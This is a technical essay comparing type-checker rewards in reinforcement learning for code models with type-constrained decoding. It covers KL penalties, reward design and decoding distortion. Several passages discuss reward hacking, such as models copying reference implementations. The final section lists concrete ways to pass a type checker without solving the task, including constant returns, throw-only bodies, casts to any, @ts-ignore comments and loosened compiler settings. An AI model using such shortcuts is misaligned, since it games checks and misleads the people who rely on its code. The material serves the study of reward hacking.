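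They recognised that this reward was easy to satisfy. A string of spaces compiles. In code completion, where the model receives the first part of a function and writes the rest, the first part may already compile by itself, and then the model can "fool the compiler easily". They warned that reinforcement learning is good at finding such opportunities. Their modified reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)),

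where ρ is a reference model, a copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model makes a program more likely than the reference model does. Wang and colleagues also set a minimum length for the model's output and counted blank output as a failure.

CompCoder also had a discriminator, a small network that learned to predict whether a program would compile. It trained together with the code model and, in the full system, selected the final answer from several candidates. Each component was tested on Python functions with the last 25 tokens missing.

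| Version | Programs that compile (%) |
|---|---|
| CodeGPT after ordinary fine-tuning | 46.84 |
| With the discriminator during training | 64.88 |
| With the compilation reward | 76.48 |
| With both during training | 83.14 |
| With both, and the discriminator choosing the answer | 94.48 |

The reward alone produced 30 points of the 48-point gain. The full system raised the average compilation rate from 44.18% to 89.18% across gaps of 25 to 45 tokens. When the model wrote whole functions from descriptions, the rate rose from 70.3% to 96.2%.

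Wang and colleagues did not run the programs on tests. They measured how closely the text resembled the original function, and this score barely changed between CodeGPT (64.47) and CompCoder (64.53). The model had probably not started writing trivial code on a large scale, because such code would have looked very different from the originals. But a program that differs from a correct one by a single character can still be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that compiling does not guarantee correctness and name unit tests as the next step.

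### The KL penalty

The log ratio in CompCoder's reward, averaged over programs that the model samples, is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Suppose the reference model would write a particular odd program once in 10,000 attempts, and training has raised this to one in two. The log ratio is log 5,000 ≈ 8.5. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.85, which cancels most of a reward of 1. A program whose probability has not changed incurs no penalty.

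The KL penalty depends on how unlikely a program was under the reference model, not on whether the program is useful. If the reference model already writes `return false` in one attempt out of ten, raising that to one in two adds a penalty of only 0.1 × log 5 ≈ 0.16 to each such attempt, where 0.1 is the KL coefficient. The penalty is therefore better at preventing unusual exploits than common ones. Ideally, training with this penalty produces the reference model's distribution reweighted towards programs that pass, with programs that earn equal rewards keeping their original proportions.

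The reference model is usually fixed, but Wang and colleagues updated theirs during training, so their penalty limited how far the model moved in each stage more than how far it moved overall. GRPO normally puts the KL term directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Biagiola and colleagues did this with a coefficient of 0.04 in their experiment with a type-checker reward. That coefficient is not comparable with β in CompCoder's formula, because GRPO rescales the rewards but not the KL term.

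Some recent work omits the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, keeps only GRPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction from its value under the model that produced the samples. This restrains each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change in the model.

### Reward ladders

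Where tests are available, a reward can give a little credit for compiling and much more for being correct. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called PPOCoder with four levels:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| compilation error | −1 |
| error while running | −0.6 |
| fails a unit test | −0.3 |
| passes all unit tests | +1 |

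For tasks without tests, PPOCoder gives a reward of +1 if the program compiles and −1 if it doesn't. Because this signal arrives only after the whole program is finished, Shojaee and colleagues added two scores for resembling a reference solution. One is the share of the solution's syntactic building blocks that appear in the program, and the other compares how data flows between variables in the two. They also subtracted a KL penalty at every token. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same four reward levels.

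Designers disagree about how much reward to give a program that compiles and runs but fails every test. The table below compares PPOCoder with three recent designs, from *SecureCodeRL* (2026), *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) and *SimHack* (2026), a study of reward hacking. The last column shows where this program's score falls between the score for not compiling and the score for passing every test.

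| Design | Does not compile | Runs, fails all tests | Passes everything | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCoder | −1 | −0.3 | +1 | 35% |
| SecureCodeRL | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 60% |
| Let Execution Do the Teaching | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | 33% |
| SimHack | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 14% |

SecureCodeRL gives the 0.6 to any Python program that runs without an error and prints something. This is meant to discourage programs that print nothing, a common failure in that project.

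With GRPO, these differences disappear when a task is too hard for the model. Suppose none of the eight programs passes a test, five run and fail, and three do not compile. Under PPOCoder's scores, the five receive −0.3 each and the three receive −1. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.77 and −1.29, the same as when the type checker supplied the whole reward. Any of the designs in the table would give the same result, because the group contains only two different scores. On such a task, a ladder rewards only compiling, and the amount of credit the designer assigned to compiling has no effect.

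*Kevin* (2025), on training models to write fast GPU code, reports a similar problem. Small models often failed to write a correct program, and some copied or called the reference implementation instead. These programs were probably the only ones in their group to earn a reward, so the normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger model, but it still found some shortcuts. They then gave zero reward to any program that used the reference library's functions.

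### Rewards for having fewer errors

A pass-or-fail verdict treats a program with one type error the same as a program with ten. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead used a graded score from Pylint, a tool that checks Python programs for errors, suspicious code and poor style without running them. They ran Pylint only on programs with valid syntax and divided its mark out of ten by ten. Programs in a group rarely all get the same mark, so the model can still learn from this reward when it would learn nothing from a pass-or-fail one.

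Yang and colleagues also used the location of the errors. Their models wrote web apps with React, a JavaScript library. Each line the compiler flagged received a penalty, and lines up to three away received smaller ones. Every token then had its own advantage, so code far from an error was no longer penalized for it. More than 80% of the apps compiled after 40 training steps, whereas ordinary GRPO needed about 90 steps to reach that level. Both versions also used scores from other language models that judged the apps.

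*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, by Yifan Zhang, proposes a reward for coding agents, which change an existing project in many small steps. It scores the state of the project before and after each step and rewards the difference. The score is

Φ = −w_D D + w_S S + w_A A,

where D is the number of diagnostics, meaning the problems that the type checker reports. S runs from 0 to 1 and measures how safe a proposed edit is to apply. A, also from 0 to 1, is the tool's confidence that it has found the piece of code the agent meant. The w's are weights. The reward for a step is

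r = γ Φ(after) − Φ(before) − w_E E,

where E is 1 if the tool reports a failure, such as a conflict between edits, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

Zhang works through an example with γ = 1 and weights of 0.5 for D, 0.4 for S, 0.1 for A and 0.5 for E. The agent renames a function, and diagnostics (D) fall from 5 to 2, S rises from 0 to 1, and A rises from 0.70 to 0.94. The reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. An edit that changes none of these values but causes a conflict gets a reward of −0.5.

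Rewarding the change in the number of errors keeps the agent from earning reward by introducing errors and then fixing them. If it introduces three errors and then removes them, it loses 1.5 and gains 1.5, for a net reward of zero.

Zhang proves that, with γ = 1, a step never gets a negative reward if the number of diagnostics does not rise over the same part of the project, neither S nor A falls, and the tool does not report a failure. This follows because no term in the reward can be negative under these conditions.

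The converse does not hold, because a step can earn a positive reward and still make something worse. For example, removing two diagnostics (+1) outweighs a complete loss of safety (−0.4). Some good steps also get negative rewards. If an agent adds a parameter to a function before updating its ten call sites, it loses 5 points for the ten new diagnostics and recovers them only later. If γ is below 1, the guarantee fails altogether. With γ = 0.9, an agent that does nothing gets −0.04 in a project with Φ = 0.4 and +0.35 in a project with seven errors and Φ = −3.5.

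The result also doesn't show whether the program does its task. Deleting a function that contains three errors earns the same 1.5 as repairing it, as long as no other code depends on the function. Zhang intends the agent to get a reward for completing the task as well. A classic theorem states that adding a difference of this kind to such a reward leaves the best strategy unchanged, but it applies here only if w_E is zero and the agent can base its choices on everything that Φ measures. For tasks that end, Φ must also have a fixed final value; otherwise the total reward still depends on how many diagnostics remain. Zhang did not train a model with this reward, so its practical effect is unknown.

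### The whole reward, a part of it, or a gate

Of the eight attempts at `is_int`, three are ill-typed, three (including `return false`) are well-typed but fail tests, and two are correct. When the checker acts as a gate, a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes both the type checker and all the tests, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much the GRPO advantages depend on the checker's role.

| Programs | Checker is the whole reward | PPOCoder's ladder | Gate before tests |
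|---|---|---|---|
| two correct | +0.77 | +1.59 | +1.73 |
| three well-typed but wrong | +0.77 | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| three ill-typed | −1.29 | −0.98 | −0.58 |

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to write React apps with a reward that came only from the compiler and a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code and bad style. The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but their visual quality stagnated. In a typical example, the model wrote a heading and a few input fields, followed by meaningless repeated words, and the page was blank. Quality improved once the reward included a language model's judgement of whether the code did the task.

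When the checker supplies only part of the reward, the weight given to each part matters. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* advises against sums in which other scores can make up for failing the tests, and calls fixed weights fragile because a frequent signal can outweigh a rare one. Yang and colleagues recommend capping each local penalty and weighting the overall result much more heavily. In GRPO, the heavier weight helps only if the overall result varies within the group. When every program fails the tests, the smaller signal determines the update by itself, as in the ladder example.

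A gate avoids that problem because a well-typed program that fails the tests never earns more than an ill-typed one. However, the model then learns nothing from a group without a correct program, not even to avoid type errors. In Java or Rust, a type-checking gate adds little to a reward based on tests, since an ill-typed program normally can't run at all. It can make a difference in TypeScript, where a program with a type error in `parseInt(num, 10)` may pass every test if the error doesn't prevent it from running. The gate would still give that program a reward of zero.

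The survey suggests the reverse order, in which other signals count only for programs that pass the tests. Passing programs with the fewest type-checker diagnostics could then earn extra credit, and `return false` would earn nothing.

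## How far does each method move the model from its original distribution?

Type-constrained decoding and type-checker rewards both change how often the model writes each program, though only the reward changes the model's parameters. We can compare the two methods by measuring how far each resulting distribution is from the original model's distribution with ill-typed programs removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

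### The conditional target

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes program y, and let Z be the total probability of all well-typed programs. The conditional target is the distribution

p\*(y) = p(y) / Z if y is well-typed, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one again without changing their ratios, so a well-typed program that was twice as likely as another well-typed program remains twice as likely.

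Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, trained a small Python model towards a target of this kind, with valid syntax as the condition. They note that no other distribution over valid programs is as close to the original model in KL divergence. To see why, take any distribution q that produces only well-typed programs. For all of these programs p(y) = Z p\*(y), and therefore

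KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p\*) + log(1/Z).

The first term on the right is zero if q is the conditional target and positive otherwise. A method that always produces well-typed code must therefore move the model by at least log(1/Z). If the model writes well-typed code half the time, the minimum is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If it does so 98% of the time, the minimum is about 0.02 nats.

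Rejection sampling matches the target distribution exactly. The model writes a whole program, an ordinary type checker checks it, and the model starts again if the program fails. This takes 1/Z attempts on average. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that the number of attempts can grow quickly with program length. If every token has a probability e of introducing an error, a program of d tokens needs 1/(1 − e)^d attempts on average. That is about 1.8 for 100 tokens at an error rate of 0.6%, but about 28,500 for 200 tokens at 5%.

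Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability 0.5, a trivial well-typed one such as `return false` with probability 0.2, and ill-typed code with probability 0.3. Then Z, the probability of well-typed code, is 0.7. The conditional target gives the correct program probability 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714 and the trivial one 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286, and its distance from the original distribution is log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 nats. Rejection sampling needs 1.43 attempts on average. Both programs become more likely by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Conditioning cannot lower functional correctness as long as the checker accepts every correct program.

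An incomplete constrainer breaks that condition. Suppose it rejects half of the correct programs because they call helper functions defined further down, but still accepts `return false`. The accepted programs have a total probability of 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, so conditioning on acceptance gives the correct programs a probability of 0.556 and the trivial one 0.444. Correct programs were 2.5 times as likely as the trivial one and are now only 1.25 times as likely, without any training. The distance from the original distribution is also larger, at 0.80 nats.

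The TypeScript results allow a rough estimate of this effect. When Gemma 2 2B wrote programs for HumanEval without constraints, about 89% compiled and about 68% also passed the constrainer. Pooled over all tasks, log(1/Z) is about 0.12 nats for the compiler and 0.38 for the constrainer, but tasks differ widely. Biagiola and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten of the model's programs passed the constrainer on 37 of the 159 tasks. If those rates are accurate, the distance on these tasks is more than 2.3 nats.

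### What a KL-penalised reward converges to

Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution q that maximises

average reward under q − β KL(q ‖ p).

To find it, define

q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / C,

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log C − β KL(q ‖ q\*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest, at zero, when q = q\*. So q\* is the unique optimum.

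With a reward of 1 for well-typed programs and 0 for the rest, the optimum multiplies the probability of every well-typed program by exp(1/β) and then rescales. For β = 0.5 the multiplier is e² ≈ 7.39. The example probabilities of 0.5 for the correct program, 0.2 for the trivial one and 0.3 for ill-typed code become 3.69, 1.48 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.675, 0.270 and 0.055. The correct program is still 2.5 times as likely as the trivial one. A smaller β brings the optimum closer to the conditional target. At β = 0.1, about one program in 50,000 would be ill-typed.

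Without the penalty there is no unique optimum, because every distribution over well-typed programs has an average reward of 1. The last three rows of this table are equally good by that measure.

| Distribution | Correct | Trivial | Ill-typed | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.270 | 0.055 | 0.19 |
| Conditional target | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.36 |
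| Always correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always trivial | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

Korbak and colleagues' experiment shows that training can drift toward short functions when the reward doesn't favor any of these optima over the others. Their 117-million-parameter model wrote Python functions without a prompt, and 56% of them initially had valid syntax. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for valid syntax raised that share quickly, but the functions became much shorter, and most were one-liners. One typical sample only called `self.write("ready")`.

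They also tried rewarding each valid program with its probability under the original model, but the result was worse. The average reward is highest when the model always writes the single most probable valid program, and the model collapsed onto one short function, `set_OwnerId`.

Training towards the conditional target itself worked. Each sampled program gets a weight of p(y)/q(y) if it is valid and 0 if not, where q is a recent copy of the model in training. Suppose the model has drifted and now writes the trivial program 90% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time. The trivial program gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 and the correct one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5, which pulls the model back. With this method, the share of valid functions rose while their length and complexity fell only slightly. Korbak and colleagues could apply it only to generation without a prompt, because Z is different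 for every prompt.

### Why training can still favour the trivial program

Under the formula for q\*, two programs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. A type-checker reward with a KL penalty therefore doesn't in itself favour `return false` over a correct solution if both type-check. If a trained model does shift towards trivial programs, the cause must be something the formula doesn't include.

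Weak regularisation is one possible explanation. With no penalty, a model that always writes trivial programs earns as much reward as any other model whose programs always type-check, so where training ends up depends on chance. A very small β has a similar effect in practice. The optimum is still unique, but among well-typed programs the pull towards it is weak, and training may stop long before reaching it.

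Training also only approximates the optimum. It uses a handful of samples per prompt, and even exact gradients would not preserve the ratios during training. In the simplest case, where every program has its own adjustable score and there is no penalty, a gradient step raises the scores of well-typed programs in proportion to how common they already are, so the most common one gains probability relative to the others. That is the correct program in our example, but it would be a trivial program on a task where the model mostly writes that. GRPO's averaging over tokens, described earlier, adds a preference for short programs.

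The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. `return false` type-checks in any function that returns a boolean, while a correct solution usually suits only its own task, so small updates from many prompts can add up in favour of the trivial pattern. Good patterns, such as converting a number to a string before passing it to `parseInt`, can spread in the same way. We can't tell from the mathematics which effect is larger.

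Biagiola and colleagues found that GRPO training with a KL term lowered Gemma 2 2B's functional correctness in unconstrained decoding. Training to the exact optimum with a complete checker could not have lowered it, so the drop must come from imperfect training, from generalisation across prompts, or from the reward, which used the incomplete constrainer as its checker.

### Masking misses the target too

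Constrained decoding with a sound constrainer also produces only well-typed programs, apart from those it never finishes, so it moves the model at least log(1/Z) from its original distribution. It usually moves the model further, whether the decoder masks the whole vocabulary or draws and rejects one token at a time.

The following example adapts one from *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026). A model starts a program with prefix A 40% of the time and prefix B 60% of the time. Only 10% of its continuations after A are well-typed, while all of its continuations after B are.

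- The well-typed programs have a total probability of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.64.
- The conditional target gives A a probability of 0.04/0.64 = 0.0625.
- Masking gives A a probability of 0.4, because A can still be completed and the constrainer has no reason to block it.

The constrainer begins to block continuations only after the model has sampled A. The conditional target is log(1/0.64) ≈ 0.45 nats from the original model. If a single token after A decides whether the program is well-typed, the masked distribution is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.04) ≈ 0.92 nats from the original model.

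Alpay and Senturk explain the error with the survival probability h, the chance that the model would end up with a valid program if it continued from a given point without any constraint. In the conditional target, the probability of the next token v is

p(v) × h(after v) / h(now).

Mathematicians call this reweighting a Doob h-transform. For prefix A it gives 0.4 × 0.1/0.64 = 0.0625. Masking checks only whether h is zero, so it treats a token that almost always leads to an ill-typed program the same as one that never does. At each step, masking matches the conditional target exactly when h is the same for every allowed token.

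Alpay and Senturk also bound the error at a single step. The KL divergence from masking to the target is at most log(h_max/h_min), where h_max and h_min are the highest and lowest survival probabilities among the allowed tokens. In the example, the bound is log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, and the actual error is 0.47 nats. The bound guarantees little when some allowed token has almost no chance of surviving, which is also when masking can do the most harm.

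Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use a different quantity, the feasible mass α. This is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at one step. Masking changes the next-token distribution by log(1/α), which is the smallest change that removes the forbidden tokens. Over a whole program,

KL(masked ‖ original) = average of the sum of log(1/α) over all steps,

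where the average is over programs written under the mask. Reddy and colleagues call this sum a projection tax. In the example, the first step costs nothing because both prefixes are allowed. The step after A costs log 10 ≈ 2.30, and 40% of programs pay it, which again gives 0.92.

Masking makes the smallest possible change at each step, but not the smallest change overall. It divides the probability of each valid program by the product of the α's along its path. This multiplies the probability of the programs after A by ten and leaves that of the programs after B unchanged, whereas conditioning multiplies both by 1.56. Programs with the most blocked alternatives along their paths therefore gain the most.

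The TypeScript constrainer's acceptance rates, given earlier, are averages of the feasible mass, the probability the model gives to tokens the constrainer allows. Gemma 2 2B's rate of 99.4% implies that constrained decoding diverges from the original distribution by at least about 0.6 nats over a 100-token program. For the 27B model, at 99.9%, the divergence is at least 0.1 nats. Biagiola and colleagues also found that constrained programs are often less likely under the original model than unconstrained ones.

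### Learning from dead ends

A decoder needs an estimate of h to correct the distortion. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a way to obtain one, called grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, first assumes that every unexplored continuation is valid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that ASAp then removes the probability of each invalid prefix it encounters, so its estimates start too high and come down.

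In a standard test case, a model writes five random bits, and the only valid outputs are 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Each of the 17 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all samples begin with 0 and can then continue only with 0s. After ASAp samples 00000 once, it has recorded that a 1 was forbidden at each of the last four positions. It lowers its estimate of h after an initial 0 to (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so the next sample is 00000 with a probability of exactly 1/17.

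However, the first sample gets no benefit, and real programs have far more dead ends than this. Melcer and colleagues tested a version of ASAp that restarts from the beginning after each error. When they asked Mistral 7B to write short texts without a particular vowel, ASAp often reached the limit of 2,000 model calls after only a few words.

Masking was fast on the same task but often produced odd text. Asked to explain how to tie a tie without the letter "i", the model wrote "necktube" for "necktie" and "unches" for "inches". In other answers it dropped letters or replaced them with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. Raters gave the masked text 3.56 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.68 for unconstrained text that ignored the rule. Blocking tokens during decoding can thus lead a model to follow a rule literally but miss its purpose, even without any training.

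Melcer and colleagues designed a compromise that backtracks part of the way after an error and usually keeps most of the text. It scored 4.52 for quality and needed about four model calls per token of output. They also tried it on Python code, using a detector built on the type checker Pyright to find non-existent names. The table covers the 233 tasks where the choice of method changed at least one of StarCoder2 15B's outputs.

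| Method | pass@1 (%) | Model calls per output token |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 21.4 | 1.00 |
| Masking | 22.1 | 1.01 |
| Partial backtracking | 25.9 | 1.08 |
| ASAp | 26.1 | 1.56 |

Masking achieved little of the possible improvement, even though it used the same detector as the two methods below it. Results over the whole benchmark ranged only from 30.6% for unconstrained decoding to 31.6% for both corrections, because most outputs never triggered the detector.

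### Backtracking when the probabilities change

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) uses the same kind of estimate but lets the decoder revise the program it is currently writing. Its main example is a function that should compute the rank of a matrix with PyTorch 2.0, a machine learning library. The model assigns a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Under masking, the model usually begins with `matrix`, since some valid names start that way. The mask then blocks `rank`, so the model writes `power` instead, and the probability of `matrix_power` rises to 58%.

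As soon as `rank` proves invalid, AdapTrack recalculates the probability of starting with `matrix`, which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55/60.46 ≈ 0.9% and otherwise goes back and picks a different start. Since the decoder initially picks `matrix` 60.46% of the time, it ends up with `matrix` in 0.55% of cases, which matches the recalculated probability. A small change in the estimate rarely causes backtracking. Li and colleagues prove that the programs explored during decoding keep their original proportions.

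In a test of TensorFlow functions whose names had changed, AdapTrack raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's accuracy from 11% under masking to 51%. In real code from GitHub that used the same functions, four models gained 11 to 14 percentage points. AdapTrack made about 60% more model calls than masking when the names had changed and 20% more when they had not. Going back at most eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

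AdapTrack's gains over masking were much smaller with the TypeScript type constrainer than in the tests with renamed functions. When the models sampled at temperature 1, AdapTrack raised the chance of solving a HumanEval or MBPP task within three attempts by 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points. When they chose the most probable token at each step, pass@1 rose by 0.6 to 5.0 points. Distortion therefore reduces the number of correct programs in ordinary TypeScript too. Backtracking can't recover programs that the constrainer wrongly rejects. On MBPP, StarCoder2 7B did better without any constraint (56.7%) than with AdapTrack (54.4%).

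### Estimating survival from the parser

Backtracking repeats its work for every program. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead learn the correction once for each grammar. They sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model and record whether each is valid. They then fit a small model, as simple as a logistic regression, to predict this outcome at every token. Its inputs are the candidate token, the parser's position in the grammar and the state of any partly written word. During decoding, their system, SHIM, multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the predicted chance that the output will be valid, which is an estimate of h.

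On 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers, SHIM's average KL divergence from the conditional target was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's. ASAp's divergence was higher than masking's, probably because the researchers stopped it after 100 samples per grammar. The logistic regression version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. SHIM's results on four database queries were mixed, and masking was closer to the target on the only query that combined two tables.

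Özgü and colleagues tested their correction only on grammars. A version for types would need more inputs, because two TypeScript programs can be at the same point in the grammar but have different variables in scope. The correction also doesn't change which tokens are allowed, so it would not restore the programs that an incomplete constrainer forbids.

### Drafting first

Reddy and colleagues instead change the model's context. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the final answer under constraint with the draft added to the prompt. The allowed tokens are the same as before, but the draft can make them much more probable, which raises the feasible mass and lowers the projection tax.

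In one example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer, in JSON format. Under plain masking it answered 27, the value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it gave the correct answer, 14. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, drafting raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right format from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters. It also improved results in all the other combinations of six models and four datasets.

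Reddy and colleagues also checked whether the required format itself caused the drop. On harder mathematics problems, describing the format in the prompt lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28 points.

I don't think all of that loss is due to distortion in the sense used above. When a format allows only one next token, masking and conditioning agree at that step, however improbable the token is. The conditional target could therefore give the same wrong answer. A format with room for only the answer prevents the model from working the problem out first, which a draft lets it do. Drafting replaces the original target with a better one instead of sampling from it. This might also help code models, for example by letting them plan around features that the constrainer doesn't support, but the experiments covered only mathematics,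 logic and short summaries.

### Where KL divergence misleads

KL divergence is a reasonable measure of optimisation pressure because it shows how far a method has moved the probabilities from their original values. But it is a poor measure of exploitation because it ignores whether a program is useful, which is also why the KL penalty is an imperfect defence. In the three-program example, a model that always writes the correct program is 0.69 nats from the original, and so is one that writes the trivial program 68% of the time and the correct one 32% of the time.

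An exploit can even be closer to the original distribution than a correct solution. If the original model writes the trivial program with probability 0.6 and the correct one with probability 0.1, a model that always writes the trivial program has a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from the original, while one that always writes the correct program has a divergence of 2.30 nats. A limit of 1 nat would therefore allow the model to write the trivial program every time, but not the correct one.

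Harmless changes can also produce a large KL divergence. Suppose a program has ten variables, and the model used to choose between two names for each with equal probability. If it now always uses the same names, the divergence rises by 10 × log 2 ≈ 6.9 nats, though every program behaves as it did before. Conversely, a harmful change on a few prompts can have little effect on the average over many. If a model switches entirely to the trivial program on one prompt in a hundred, at 1.61 nats each, the average rises by only 0.016 nats.

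The share of well-typed programs that pass the tests is more informative. In the example, it is 0.714 for the original model, the KL-penalised optimum and the conditional target, and it falls if a method shifts probability towards well-typed programs that don't work. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the share was about 39% before any constraint or training. A fall can have causes other than training. For example, the constrainer that rejected half of the correct programs lowered the share from 0.714 to 0.556.

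## Which ways of passing the checker without solving the task are open under each method?

A well-typed program may fail its tests because it contains a mistake or because it doesn't attempt the task. A model can easily avoid the task by returning any value of the right type or by using an escape hatch, which is a language feature or comment that turns off type checking locally. The examples below all use a function that should return the median of a list of numbers.

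### From constants to compiler settings

The simplest exploit is a constant:

```ts
function median(values: number[]): number {
  return 0;
}
```

No type checker can rule out returning `0` from a function that should compute a number from a list, because `0` is a number and is the right answer for some lists. A function whose return type is `void`, meaning it returns nothing, can pass with an empty body.

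More demanding signatures leave less room for constants. A function with the signature `first<T>(items: T[]): T` must work for every element type `T`, so no literal fits. But a function that only throws an error fits any signature:

```ts
function median(values: number[]): number {
  throw new Error("Not implemented");
}
```

TypeScript accepts this because execution never reaches the end of the function. The endless loop `while (true) {}` passes for the same reason.

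Casts to `any` let the model write code that looks like a solution:

```ts
function median(values: number[]): number {
  return (values as any).median();
}
```

TypeScript allows every operation on a value of type `any`, so if an array has that type, a call to a `median` method passes the checker. Arrays have no such method, and the program crashes when it runs. Total TypeScript, a site that teaches the language, gives a similar example. A double cast such as `"none" as unknown as number` also passes, although the value is still a string.

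A suppression comment has much the same effect:

```ts
function median(values: number[]): number {
  // @ts-ignore
  return values.median();
}
```

`@ts-ignore` hides any type error on the next line. `@ts-expect-error` does the same but produces an error if there is none to hide, and `@ts-nocheck` at the top of a file turns off type checking for the whole file.

If the model can change the signature, it doesn't need a cast:

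```ts
function median(values: any): any {
  return values.median();
}
```

An agent that can edit a whole project may also be able to change the compiler's settings. With `strictNullChecks` off, for example, TypeScript accepts `return null;` in a function that should return a number.

The last kind of exploit uses the unsoundness of TypeScript's own type system:

```ts
function median(values: number[]): number {
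  const sorted: number[] = [];
  return sorted[0];
}
```

By default, the compiler assumes that every position in a `number[]` holds a number, so it accepts this code even though the list is empty and the function returns `undefined`. Here `return 0` would pass the type checker just as well, but indexing an empty list also passes in `first<T>`, where returning a constant doesn't.

### The `any` type inside the constrainer

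The constrainer by Mündler and colleagues supports casts to `any`, so constrained decoding does not by itself prevent a model from using them to pass the checker without solving the task. How much a cast helps depends on what the constrainer allows the model to write next.

The constrainer could follow TypeScript, which allows every operation on an `any` value and accepts it almost anywhere. The model could then write `(values as any).median()` or pass `num as any` to `parseInt`. The constrainer could instead treat `any` as an ordinary type without members. The model could still write the cast, but it couldn't call a method on the result or return it as a number. Either treatment would be sound, because TypeScript accepts everything the stricter one allows.

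The published rules describe a core language without casts, so they don't settle which treatment of `any` applies. Under these rules, the constrainer looks up the members of each type, and its search succeeds only when the current type equals the goal. Applied literally to `any`, they give the stricter treatment. But the TypeScript version extends the rules in many places, and its developers frequently compared its behaviour with that of the official compiler. Users should assume that code can get past the type checker through `any` until they have tested the tool.

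Under type constraints, the model can also pass the checker by throwing an error. The constrainer supports `throw`, but under the core rules only a `return` statement satisfies the requirement to return a value. The model may therefore have to add `return 0;` after the `throw`. That line never runs, but TypeScript accepts it by default.

### Why suppression comments have no effect on the constrainer

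The constrainer also supports comments, but `@ts-ignore` has no effect there. The TypeScript compiler discards errors on the line below that comment. Mündler and colleagues wrote their own parser, which skips comments. This parser rejects `values.median` at the letter `e` with or without `@ts-ignore`, because `map` is the only array member that starts with `m`.

This protection depends on the checker, not on when it runs. Biagiola and colleagues took their training reward from the constrainer's own type checker, so a suppression comment could not have earned any reward in their experiment. It could have done so if they had used the TypeScript compiler.

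The table compares Mündler and colleagues' constrainer with a reward of 1 for every program the TypeScript compiler accepts. "Reinforced" means the exploit becomes more likely whenever it passes and another attempt at the same task fails.

| Exploit | Type-constrained decoding | Type-checker reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or empty body | available | reinforced |
| Only throws or loops forever | available | reinforced |
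| `any` and unchecked casts | cast available, further use uncertain | reinforced |
| Suppression comments | blocked | reinforced |
| Looser signature | blocked if the prompt supplies the signature | reinforced if the model writes the signature |
| Looser compiler settings | blocked | reinforced if the model can edit the settings |
| Unsound operations | available | reinforced |

In both groups' experiments, the prompt supplied the signature and the model wrote a single function, so the model could not loosen the signature or the type checker's settings under either method. Coding agents that work on whole projects can usually loosen both.

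### What carries over to the next program

Constrained decoding can make an exploit more likely within one program. Suppose that after `parseInt(num` a model gives `, 10)` a probability of 90%, `.toString()` 8% and the cast ` as any` 2%. If the constrainer blocks only `, 10)`, the probability of the cast rises to 20%. In the next program it is 2% again, because the model's parameters have not changed.

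A type-checker reward initially favors the same two remaining options, since they pass and `, 10)` fails. But training changes the model's parameters, so the cast is more likely the next time, perhaps also in functions that never call `parseInt`, and later updates can raise its probability further. The main difference between the methods is that a constrainer can lead the model to write a bad program but leaves the parameters unchanged, so it doesn't make the model more likely to write others.

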